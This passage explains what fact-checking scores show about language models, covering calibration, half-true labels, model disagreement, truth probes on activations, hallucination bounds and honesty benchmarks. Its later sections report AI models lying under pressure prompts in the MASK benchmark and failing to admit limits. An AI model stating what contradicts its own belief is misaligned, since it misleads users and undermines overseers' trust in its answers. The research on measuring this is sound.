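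A model can have low calibration error without being useful. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, a model that picks every verdict at random and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Srey and colleagues found this kind of problem in languages with little training text, where every method they tried was weak at separating true statements from false ones, so good calibration was of little use.

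In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but less so on unfamiliar kinds of task. They also introduced the P(True) measure, which they applied to the models' own answers.

Later results for small open-weight models are worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined queries that Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered with an average token probability of at least 95%. Mistral was right on 75% of them and Qwen on 74%. Discarding the least confident 30% of these answers raised accuracy only to 79% for Mistral and 82% for Qwen. Calibration also varies greatly between models. On school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports a calibration error of 6 to 8 points for Microsoft's small Phi-2 when it checked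 its own answers, and 32 to 34 points for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence is a better measure than token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that favour each, and finds that which one does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence is almost unrelated to the model's internal signal of accuracy.

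A model can be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong and still not decline to answer when it should. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's error rate fell steadily as its confidence rose, but the model tended to decline only when its confidence was below about 39%. With that threshold, it would never decline a true-or-false question, because the more likely label always has at least half of the two labels' combined probability.

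Abstentions can distort a calibration score. Yang counts every "uncertain" as wrong but keeps the confidence attached to it, so a model that is 90% sure the evidence is inadequate counts as 90% confident in a wrong answer. This may explain much of the gap in calibration error between the version that could decline (5 points) and the version that had to answer (1 point).

### Half-true claims in a true-or-false test

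The label on a claim can be uncertain too. A Florida Democratic Party television advertisement said that Rick Scott, then the state's governor, "cut education to pay for even more tax breaks" for big corporations. PolitiFact rated this "half true", partly because the link between the education cuts and the tax cuts was less clear than the advertisement suggested. *Beware of deception* (2023) uses the claim as an example of its training data. If a model had to choose between True and False, either answer would be defensible, but one would be scored as wrong.

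Ratings between true and false cover several different situations. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) notes that many apply to claims with one true part and one false part. Splitting those claims would solve the problem, but it wouldn't help with statements that are true but misleading, such as "I have never lost a game of chess" from someone who has never played. *LiveFact*'s "Ambiguous" label doesn't cover such statements.

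Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that many fact-checkers rate a claim "false" when they find no evidence for it, even without evidence against it. If a model replies "I can't confirm this" to such a claim, its answer may describe the evidence better than the label does.

These cases are common. In the PolitiFact collection that *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes, "mostly true", "half true" and "mostly false" make up 10,338 of 21,102 claims, or 49%. How a researcher turns the five ratings into two labels changes what a program that always answers "False" would score:

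| Treatment of the middle ratings | Always answering "False" |
|---|---|
| "Half true" counts as true | 56% |
| "Half true" counts as false | 73% |
| Leave out all three middle ratings | 77% |

The first two rows use the same claims and differ only in how they label the 17% rated "half true". A model that matched one row's labels perfectly would score 83% on the other's. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* counts "misleading" and "partly false" claims as false, and GPT-3.5's odds of judging these correctly were half its odds for claims rated plainly false. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) keeps five labels and merges only "pants on fire" with "false", because "pants on fire" adds ridicule but means the same degree of truth.

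Qazi and colleagues left out claims with intermediate ratings and kept 137,393 of about 241,500 distinct claims. Excluding intermediate ratings makes the labels more reliable but also removes many claims that people find hard to judge, so the models' scores are probably higher than they would be on unfiltered claims.

A claim can also be true by one official statistic and doubtful by another. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh, in *Take (No) Chances*, asked five open-weight models whether nearly half of all unemployed people in Switzerland are foreigners. Foreigners made up 53% of the unemployed people registered at job centres at the end of 2023. Their share averaged about 45% over ten years under the international definition, which includes unregistered people. The researchers labelled the claim true, but only 10% of the replies matched that label.

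The disputed statistic may not be why Qwen2.5-72B answered "False" to the claim labelled true. It answered "False" to all three of the study's claims in every run, and because the other two were false, its accuracy of 67% was the highest of the five models. Three claims are too few to show whether the statistic led to that answer or the model tends to answer "False" regardless.

### Five frontier models and no answer key

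Judges can still disagree when they have more labels to choose from. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) studied claims that users had submitted to the fact-checking service Lenz. Five closed models with web search (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5) gave each claim one of five verdicts, from True to False, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They could not abstain. All five returned a usable verdict on 997 claims.

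| Largest gap between two verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None (all five agree) | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two steps | 12% |
| Three steps | 8% |
| Four steps (True and False) | 3% |

The five models disagreed on 63% of the claims. Their verdicts were usually only one step apart in those cases, but they were at least two steps apart on 23% of all claims. All five agreed about half the time when the majority verdict was True or False, but only 5% to 11% of the time when it was one of the three middle verdicts.

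The study has no correct labels, so it can't show which model was right. If each claim has only one correct label, the models' average accuracy could be at most 77%, which is the share of verdicts that match the most common verdict on their claim. Some of the mismatches would be harmless, because two careful people might also disagree over "True" and "Mostly True".

The models rated their confidence 9 or 10 for 76% of answers, so a single model's rating could not identify the disputed claims. The lowest of the five ratings was more informative. When every model gave at least 9, only 3% of claims had verdicts two or more steps apart, compared with 54% when at least one model gave 6 or less. The models also seem to have interpreted the scale differently. Gemini gave 24 answers a confidence of 1 and never used ratings from 2 to 7. All 24 verdicts were plain True or False, so the 1 may have stood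 for "100%".

Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, which has a commercial interest in the finding that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot. The claims came from Lenz's users, and the company reworded them before the test. In ten of the 5,000 runs, a model cited Lenz's verdict on the claim. The study included no open-weight models, so their rate of disagreement could be higher or lower. Each model judged each claim only once, and a second run might have removed some of the dissent or moved it to other claims.

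## Whether the model's internal state holds more than its answer

A model that calls every claim true may still process true claims differently from false ones. Researchers can look for this difference directly in an open-weight model, because they can record the numbers the model calculates while producing its answer.

Researchers mainly use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, here truth, from the numbers that make up the model's internal state. Probes often do much better than chance, and some researchers conclude that models hold more information about truth than their answers show. Recent work suggests, however, that most of what a probe finds is already present in the probabilities the model assigns to the answer words.

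### Building a probe

A language model processes text in layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each one produces 4,096 numbers for every token, called activations or the model's hidden state. Researchers usually record the activations at the last token of a statement, because these can reflect all the text before it.

To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled statements through the model, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and stores the activations from one layer. The model doesn't need to give a verdict. A fitting procedure then looks for 4,096 weights, one per number, that make the weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this version:

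P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The weights are also called a truth direction because they give the direction from false statements to true ones.

A simpler version, the mass-mean probe, needs no fitting. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, describe it as the difference between two averages:

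θ = (mean activations of true statements) − (mean activations of false statements)

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then θ, the difference between the averages, is (2, −1). The midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.5), which scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 2.5. A new claim with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, above the midpoint's 2.5, so the probe classifies it as true.

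The last step is to test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on, preferably about another topic. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements about cities. A probe with 4,096 weights could memorise that many, and even one that does well on new cities may have learned something that applies only to cities.

### The evidence for hidden knowledge

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones on six topics, including cities and animals. That year, Marks and Tegmark found that a single direction in the activations was enough, and that a direction learned from one set of statements also worked on others. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described a pair of directions that a probe can use to tell true statements from false ones, whether or not the statements contain "not".

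More recent open models give similar results. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. On claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based dataset, linear probes were right 86% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 90% for Mistral-7B and 82% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the other two sets of natural-language items, they were right 80% to 98% of the time.

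These figures are probably too high. Aiersilan used 400 items from each dataset and tested the probes on about 80 of them. The study appears to have chosen the best of roughly 30 layers by its score on those same test items, which favours layers that scored well by chance. It also compared the probes with methods that have the model write several answers and measure how much the answers vary. Those methods didn't use the claim being judged, so they were bound to score near chance. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch. The study did not compare the probes with the models' own true-or-false verdicts, so it can't show that the hidden state held more than the answer.

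Earlier work cited in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) does make that comparison for factual questions. It scored possible answers both from hidden states and from the probabilities of the answers' tokens, and found a relative gap of 40% in favour of the hidden states.

### How much the wording gives away

A probe can also succeed because the label is visible in the text. Garg measured this for several well-known studies by training simple classifiers on short runs of letters and words, without any language model. Their accuracy is the floor. The share of the remaining room that a probe recovers is:

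share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was near chance for most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but between 0.97 and 0.99 for two datasets of number comparisons. For example, a statement that a number is larger than ninety-eight is usually false, and a classifier can learn this pattern without comparing the numbers. Results from probes trained and tested on those two datasets are therefore weak evidence about the model.

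Probes do much better than simple classifiers that use only the wording when both are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Garg trained the simple classifiers on the number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where they were right 49% of the time. The published probes reached 97%, which closes about 94% of the gap between 49% and a perfect score. When both were trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the simple classifiers scored 50% and the probes 96% to 99%. These results are good evidence that the models' activations carry information about truth beyond particular words.

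Other published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the conversation reached 92% to 98%, so these probes are little evidence that the activations hold more information than the text.

Aiersilan reports no such floor for FEVER. It would be useful there, because the annotators' changes to true claims may have left traces.

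### Negation, rewording and harder statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. Poulis and colleagues found a similar failure across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onward. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones.

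A probe would misjudge negated statements if it had learned whether the city and the country belong together, rather than whether the statement is true. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, for example, even though Paris and Australia don't belong together. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false statements in the model's internal state depended on whether the sentence was negated. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the difference, and a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects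 a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

Even in the middle layers, probes trained on simple city statements did badly on claims that require the model to look up several facts and count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's internal state therefore held some information about whether the longer claims were true, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. News claims often combine a place, a number and a date, so a probe trained on simple facts may not transfer to them.

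The prompt also affects the directions that probes find. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced directions almost at right angles to those found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements can therefore lose accuracy in some layers when used in a fact-checking test. But adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on simple facts.

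Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether a change in wording alone weakens the difference between true and false statements in a model's internal state. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, negating them, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, to estimate how unlike the training data each version was. They then fitted new probes to the altered statements, so a drop in accuracy couldn't simply mean that a probe fitted to the original statements had failed to transfer.

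Across ten open-weight models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became more surprising. This also happened on questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form. Typos and machine translation can damage a statement's meaning, which may explain part of the effect. But the problem could also affect news, where an unusual event may produce sentences unlike anything in the training data.

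The same experiment also offers some support for hidden knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true-or-false statements, the probes, which read the model's activations, declined less steeply than P(True), which uses its output probabilities.

Researchers have also questioned whether one direction could represent truth in general. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's activations carry information about whether its answer is right, but that probes trained on one task work only on others that need similar skills. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that many earlier studies relied on artificial statements, and built a more realistic dataset to test those studies' findings.

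### Probes against the model's own probabilities

Suppose a model's verdicts are no better than chance. Before crediting it with hidden knowledge, a researcher should check its probabilities for the two answer words. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases, using the AUC of those probabilities and the AUC of a probe:

| AUC from answer probabilities | AUC from a probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
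| High | High | The model ranks the claims well, but its threshold is in the wrong place |
| Near 0.5 | High | The activations hold a verdict that the answer doesn't express |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe finds nothing to recover |

One test of this used logic problems. A model read some premises and a conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed. The other half differed by one change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time and scored exactly 50%.

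Villuri and colleagues then trained a probe on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUC was 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO already had an AUC of 0.89. The model had ranked most of the conclusions correctly, but it never answered NO because its average score was 4.6 standard deviations on the YES side of the threshold.

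| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| AUC from answer probabilities | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC from a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |

Moving the threshold raised the smallest model's accuracy by 31 points without using its activations. The researchers chose the threshold using problems with other logical structures, so they weren't fitting it to the test items. Showing the model four solved examples had almost the same effect, mainly by bringing the average score back to the threshold. Contextual calibration, which corrects for the model's preference on a prompt without content, raised accuracy to only 56%, evidently because that preference differed from the model's preference on real problems.

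In 113 cases, the 8B model's written answer contained neither YES nor NO and counted as wrong. Reading the probabilities avoided this problem too.

The probe's remaining advantage was 0.08 in AUC for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the larger two. These gaps are too consistent to be chance, so some information seems to get lost between the activations and the answer, though much less than the all-YES answers suggest.

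Even the 0.96 partly reflects how plausible the conclusions sounded, not just logical reasoning. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions sounded less plausible. They therefore added a task where plausibility couldn't help, in which the model judges a statement about where an ant ends up after following directions across a grid. On short routes, the AUC was 0.59 for the small model's answer probabilities and 0.70 for the probe. On long routes, it was 0.54 and 0.58. The model apparently couldn't follow the longer routes, and the probe did only slightly better than chance.

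All of these tasks were artificial and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The method should work the same way on news claims, but the gaps could be larger or smaller.

### An advantage that depends on the task

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report a much larger advantage for activations than Villuri and colleagues found. They used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. From just 50 questions, they calculated a direction by subtracting the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one. They then scored each answer option by how far its activations lay along that direction.

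The method beat the models' own probabilities by up to 32 points on a four-option science test and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But the comparison used the average probability of the words in each answer, which also depends on how common a phrase is. By that measure, the models scored only 35% to 48% on the science test, where guessing would give 25%. A model can do better when it sees all the options together and picks one.

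The advantage also depended on the task. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to the science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, and the large gains there came only from a direction fitted to TruthfulQA itself. The right answers in TruthfulQA often reject a popular myth, so a direction fitted to them may partly detect that style of answer. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text, the science direction did 11 to 27 points worse than the models' own probabilities.

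The method didn't help when a model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's most likely answer. Choosing perfectly among the five would have given 46.7%. The researchers attribute the poor result to the difference between short answer options and the longer replies the model wrote. A direction that depends so much on format would be hard to use on news reports.

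In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that other models' activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that used a different model's activations did about as well as probes that used its own. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, a probe can succeed by recognising easy questions, without finding any information specific to the model.

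Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. Errors based on learned associations produce activations much like those of correct answers. Errors without such a basis form a separate group and are easier to detect. A false claim that links a well-known politician to a familiar kind of scandal could well belong to the group that is harder to detect.

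### What a probe can recover from a news claim

Adarsh and colleagues ran one of the few probing studies that use real political claims, with 907 claims checked by PolitiFact. They told four open-weight models to write a text supporting or refuting each claim, with and without evidence, and compared the activations. Adding evidence usually changed the direction of the difference in activations between the "true" and "false" versions, and often made it larger.

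Those two measurements can't show that the models' internal states distinguished true claims from false ones. If someone reversed the label on a claim, the difference would point the opposite way both with and without evidence, so the angle between the two differences and the ratio of their lengths would stay the same. The study therefore shows only that evidence changes how a model represents supporting and refuting a claim.

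A probe has a more basic limit for events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model's activations depend only on its weights and the prompt, so a probe can't pick out the altered vote count in the Latvian example any better than the model can. Both can still use plausibility, older facts or clues in the wording, but a probe can also learn about the event from its training labels. If a dataset has several claims for each event, as *LiveFact* does, and a researcher splits them between the training and test sets, the test might measure what the labels taught the probe. All the claims about one event should therefore go into the same set.

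The experiment that comes closest to testing this limit uses questions rather than news claims. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small open-weight models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 concerned events after the cutoff, and 153 concerned obscure facts from before it. The set includes the obscure questions because a probe could otherwise predict wrong answers from recent dates alone.

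Qwen3-1.7B answered 47% of the pre-cutoff questions correctly and 19% of the later ones. Kazei compared probes with classifiers given only the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. The probes predicted correct answers better by 2.4 points overall and 3.0 points on pre-cutoff questions, but did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. These differences were all within the normal variation between test runs. None of the tests covered the post-cutoff questions alone, so they don't directly measure how much information the activations hold about events the model never learned of.

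Kazei's work on refusals comes closer to that. Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. Kazei could make it answer by altering its activations, but most of the new answers were wrong. If the model had stored the facts and only failed to output them, more of the new answers should have been correct.

Activations do seem useful for predicting when a model will refuse. Kazei's probes distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers better than predictions based on the question alone, by 7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain on these questions was too small to distinguish from chance. But on two other sets of trivia questions, predictions of correct answers were 21 to 25 points better when based on that model's activations than when based on the questions. Kazei notes that Meta had trained Llama 3 models to refuse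 questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have made this information easier to read from the activations.

In larger models, the internal state can also show, before the model responds, that it lacks the answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested whether a probe could separate questions a model consistently answered correctly from those it never got right in eight attempts. The probe's AUC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B, while question length alone gave at most 0.58. The test left out questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, which are probably harder to classify. If the result holds for news, a program could use such a probe to decide when to search for evidence instead of asking the model for a verdict.

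## What the scores say about reliability and honesty

A score of 53% on news claims is fair evidence that a model is a poor fact-checker under the conditions of the test. It is weak evidence that much of what the model writes is false, and almost no evidence that the model is dishonest, because the test measured neither the accuracy of its writing nor its honesty.

### What a verdict is worth to a reader

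If a model is right on 53% of true claims and 53% of false ones, its verdicts are nearly useless. A verdict of "True" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.53 / 0.47 ≈ 1.13, so a reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 53%.

A one-sided model with a similar score can be more useful. The model in the 200-claim example labeled 10% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones "True", and its accuracy was 54%. Its "True" verdict multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 5, while its "False" verdict multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.98 ≈ 0.92. If those rates held up on more claims, a reader could learn something from the rare "True" verdicts but very little from the "False" ones.

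Either way, the score holds only for the prompt, the evidence and the kind of claim that the researchers used.

### From judging claims to writing them

A model that can't tell true claims from false ones will probably also write false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for base models, which have had only the initial training on text.

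Their proof uses a task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data. The other half are errors, all equally likely. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. The researcher looks up the probability that the model gives to each text and classifies the text as valid if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid texts, the result is:

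generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The generative error rate is how often the model generates an error. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the threshold and how often the training text does.

The factor of two arises because each error makes up 1/(2E) of the task's items, but the classifier wrongly accepts an error only if the model gives that text a probability above 1/E. The model therefore writes each wrongly accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the task.

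The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training data. Each valid text below the threshold gets at most 1/E, so together they get at most V/E. The rest of the probability below the threshold must fall on errors.

Suppose a model knows only that the Marseille strike closed the port for between one and ten days, and gives each length a probability of 10%. If it has to write a number, it will be wrong 90% of the time. There are nine possible errors, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. No answer reaches it. The classifier therefore rejects everything, including the correct "four days", and misclassifies half the items. Since nothing clears the threshold, δ is zero:

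2 × 0.5 − 1/9 − 0 ≈ 89%

The bound is just below the true error rate of 90%. But if the only possible answers are "True" and "False", V and E are both 1, and the bound becomes 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The model will be wrong half the time, yet a lower bound of 0 rules out nothing, since an error rate can't be negative.

Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with exactly one correct option out of C:

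generative error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest misclassification rate that models of this kind can reach

With two options, the factor is 1, not 2. "Generating" here just means picking one of the two labels, so the theorem doesn't link a model's verdicts to the sentences it writes.

### Why a news score doesn't fit the formula

Mixtral gave wrong verdicts on 47% of the claims it judged in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. Doubling that rate gives an absurdly high estimate, 94%, of how much of what it writes is false.

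One problem is that the 47% comes from the model's replies to a question, while the formula needs the error rate of a classifier that researchers build from the probabilities of the texts themselves, which *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) calls an "induced classifier". Another problem is that fact-checkers pick rumours that are plausible enough to spread, while Is-It-Valid draws its errors evenly from all the possible ones. The formula's error rate also covers only responses to the same kinds of prompt, so even with a correct figure for strike lengths, we would know little about how well the model summarises a document.

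The models tested on news also differ from those in the proof. Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. A plot they reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Most models in news tests have had such later training, and they can also decline to answer, which avoids the error altogether. The proof also assumes error-free training data, though Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data to raise the error rate.

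A related result is more relevant to news. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by seeing them. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data:

generative error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This holds with at least 99% probability. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The term with N, the number of training examples, is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns that support the predicted link between rare facts and errors.

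The length of a local strike or the count in a parliamentary vote is close to being such a fact. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did far worse on local than on national news, which fits this picture, although they tested its judgement of stories. But *Innovation* (2026) notes that, for a real model, researchers can only indirectly estimate the figures the formula needs, which are miscalibration and the probability of facts missing from the training data.

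Guo and colleagues' reviewers checked models' explanations of their verdicts and found flaws in 22% of the explanations. Checking the text directly is simpler than calculating from the verdicts, and it is a more informative way to assess the models' writing.

### Honesty needs two statements to compare

Honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what it holds to be true, whether or not that is correct. Accuracy is agreement between what it holds to be true and the facts. In the Marseille example, where the port closed for four days, the two can combine in four ways:

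| The model holds that the port closed for | It states | Accurate belief | Honest statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | Four days | Yes | Yes |
| Four days | Nine days | Yes | No |
| Nine days | Nine days | No | Yes |
| Nine days | Four days | No | No |

In the last row, the statement is true but dishonest. A news test would count the second and third rows as the same error because it records only the statement.

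*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from reliability. Each of its 1,500 examples is based on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each example, people wrote a pressure prompt, a realistic situation that gives the model a reason to say something false without telling it to lie. For the Marseille claim, a shipping firm claiming insurance for nine lost days might ask the model to draft its press statement.

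The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model answers that it doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief". Another language model classifies the position each reply takes on the proposition, and a hedge such as "some people say" doesn't count as a position.

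A model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief contradicts the known answer. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief don't count as lies. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies.

| Model | Accurate belief | Honest under pressure | Lied | Evaded, or had no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% |
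| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 18.8% | 23.5% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.6% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |

Llama-3.2-1B has the highest honesty score in the study, 86.9%, although it made an honest statement in only 14% of cases. It rarely lied, largely because it rarely took a clear position that it could contradict. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The correlation with honesty was weaker when Ren and colleagues left out cases in which a model had no belief, so small models seem honest partly because they know less.

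The method has limits. The automated labels matched human ones in 86% of 150 checked cases. The researchers built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check for it in each reply. It is also debatable whether consistent answers amount to a belief, although GPT-4o's own later reports of whether it had lied matched the labels 84% of the time.

A question like "Is this claim true?" serves the same purpose as MASK's neutral questions. A news test therefore collects at most a model's belief, with fewer checks that the belief is stable. It does not collect the second statement needed to detect a lie. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, that honesty is "operationally undefined" if researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

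### Two sets of MASK scores

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ran MASK again on a newer set of models. It gives Qwen-2.5-7B an accuracy of 50% and an honesty score of 60%, and Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 64% and an honesty score of 56%. That looks like a neat case of a less accurate model being more honest, but the original study shows the reverse:

| Model | Accuracy, Ren and colleagues | Accuracy, Shanghai AI Lab | Honesty, Ren and colleagues | Honesty, Shanghai AI Lab |
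|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 50.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 64.4% | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 72.1% | 68.8% | 72.0% | 70.6% |

Seven open-weight models appear in both studies under the same name. For six of them, the two studies' honesty scores differ by no more than 4 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, they differ by 20 points.

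A difference in scoring doesn't seem to explain this. Shanghai AI Lab's printed formula leaves out evasive replies and cases without a belief. On the original results, it would give Qwen2.5-7B about 43% and Llama-3.1-8B about 44%, far from the 60% and 56% in the report. The published scores seem to come from the original formula, except Llama-3.1-8B's, which fits neither. Until someone explains that score, comparing these two models is poor evidence that more accurate models aren't necessarily more honest.

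Qwen's 50% accuracy also isn't equivalent to random guessing, because some of the propositions ask for a number, and cases where the model has no belief seem to count against it.

The scores of Llama-3.1-70B and 405B are better evidence that reliability and honesty differ. The two models' accuracies are within about 4 points of each other in both studies, but their honesty scores are about 15 points apart.

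### A benchmark that means something else by honesty

In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models for use by Dutch public bodies. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and an honesty score of 0.14. The paper describes this as the lowest honesty score, but its results include four lower ones, from 0.08 for SmolLM3 3B to 0.12 for GPT-5 Nano.

In this test, honesty means admitting limits. The models received 530 prompts in Dutch that they supposedly couldn't or shouldn't answer directly, because the prompt contained a false premise, left out necessary information, or called for recent news, specialist expertise or something other than text. Three language models judged whether each reply acknowledged the problem, but the test did not establish what the tested models believed.

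One prompt asked who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, though the country has never had one. Apertus 70B, an open-weight Swiss model, named Dries van Agt, a man, and later in the same reply wrote that no woman had yet held the office. The benchmark scored this as dishonest. Under the definition based on belief, the reply shows confusion rather than dishonesty, and it is hard to say which of the two statements the model held to be true.

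Across all the models, Samson and colleagues found a weak tendency for more factual models to be more willing to admit their limits. GPT-4o had the highest honesty score, 0.43, with a factuality score of 0.73. The open-weight Mistral Small 24B scored 0.41 for honesty and 0.70 for factuality.

GPT-5's low score comes partly from requests for something other than text. It acknowledged a limit in 1% of these cases, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. On questions that needed recent information, GPT-5 did so in 10% of cases and GPT-4o in 61%. Samson and colleagues suggest that recent training rewards confident answers. They also turned reasoning off or as low as each model allowed, which may have affected newer models more.

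### Is a confident guess dishonest?

If a model prints "True" without a stable belief about the Marseille strike, its answer reflects ignorance, according to the view behind MASK, because a model can't lie about something it has no belief about.

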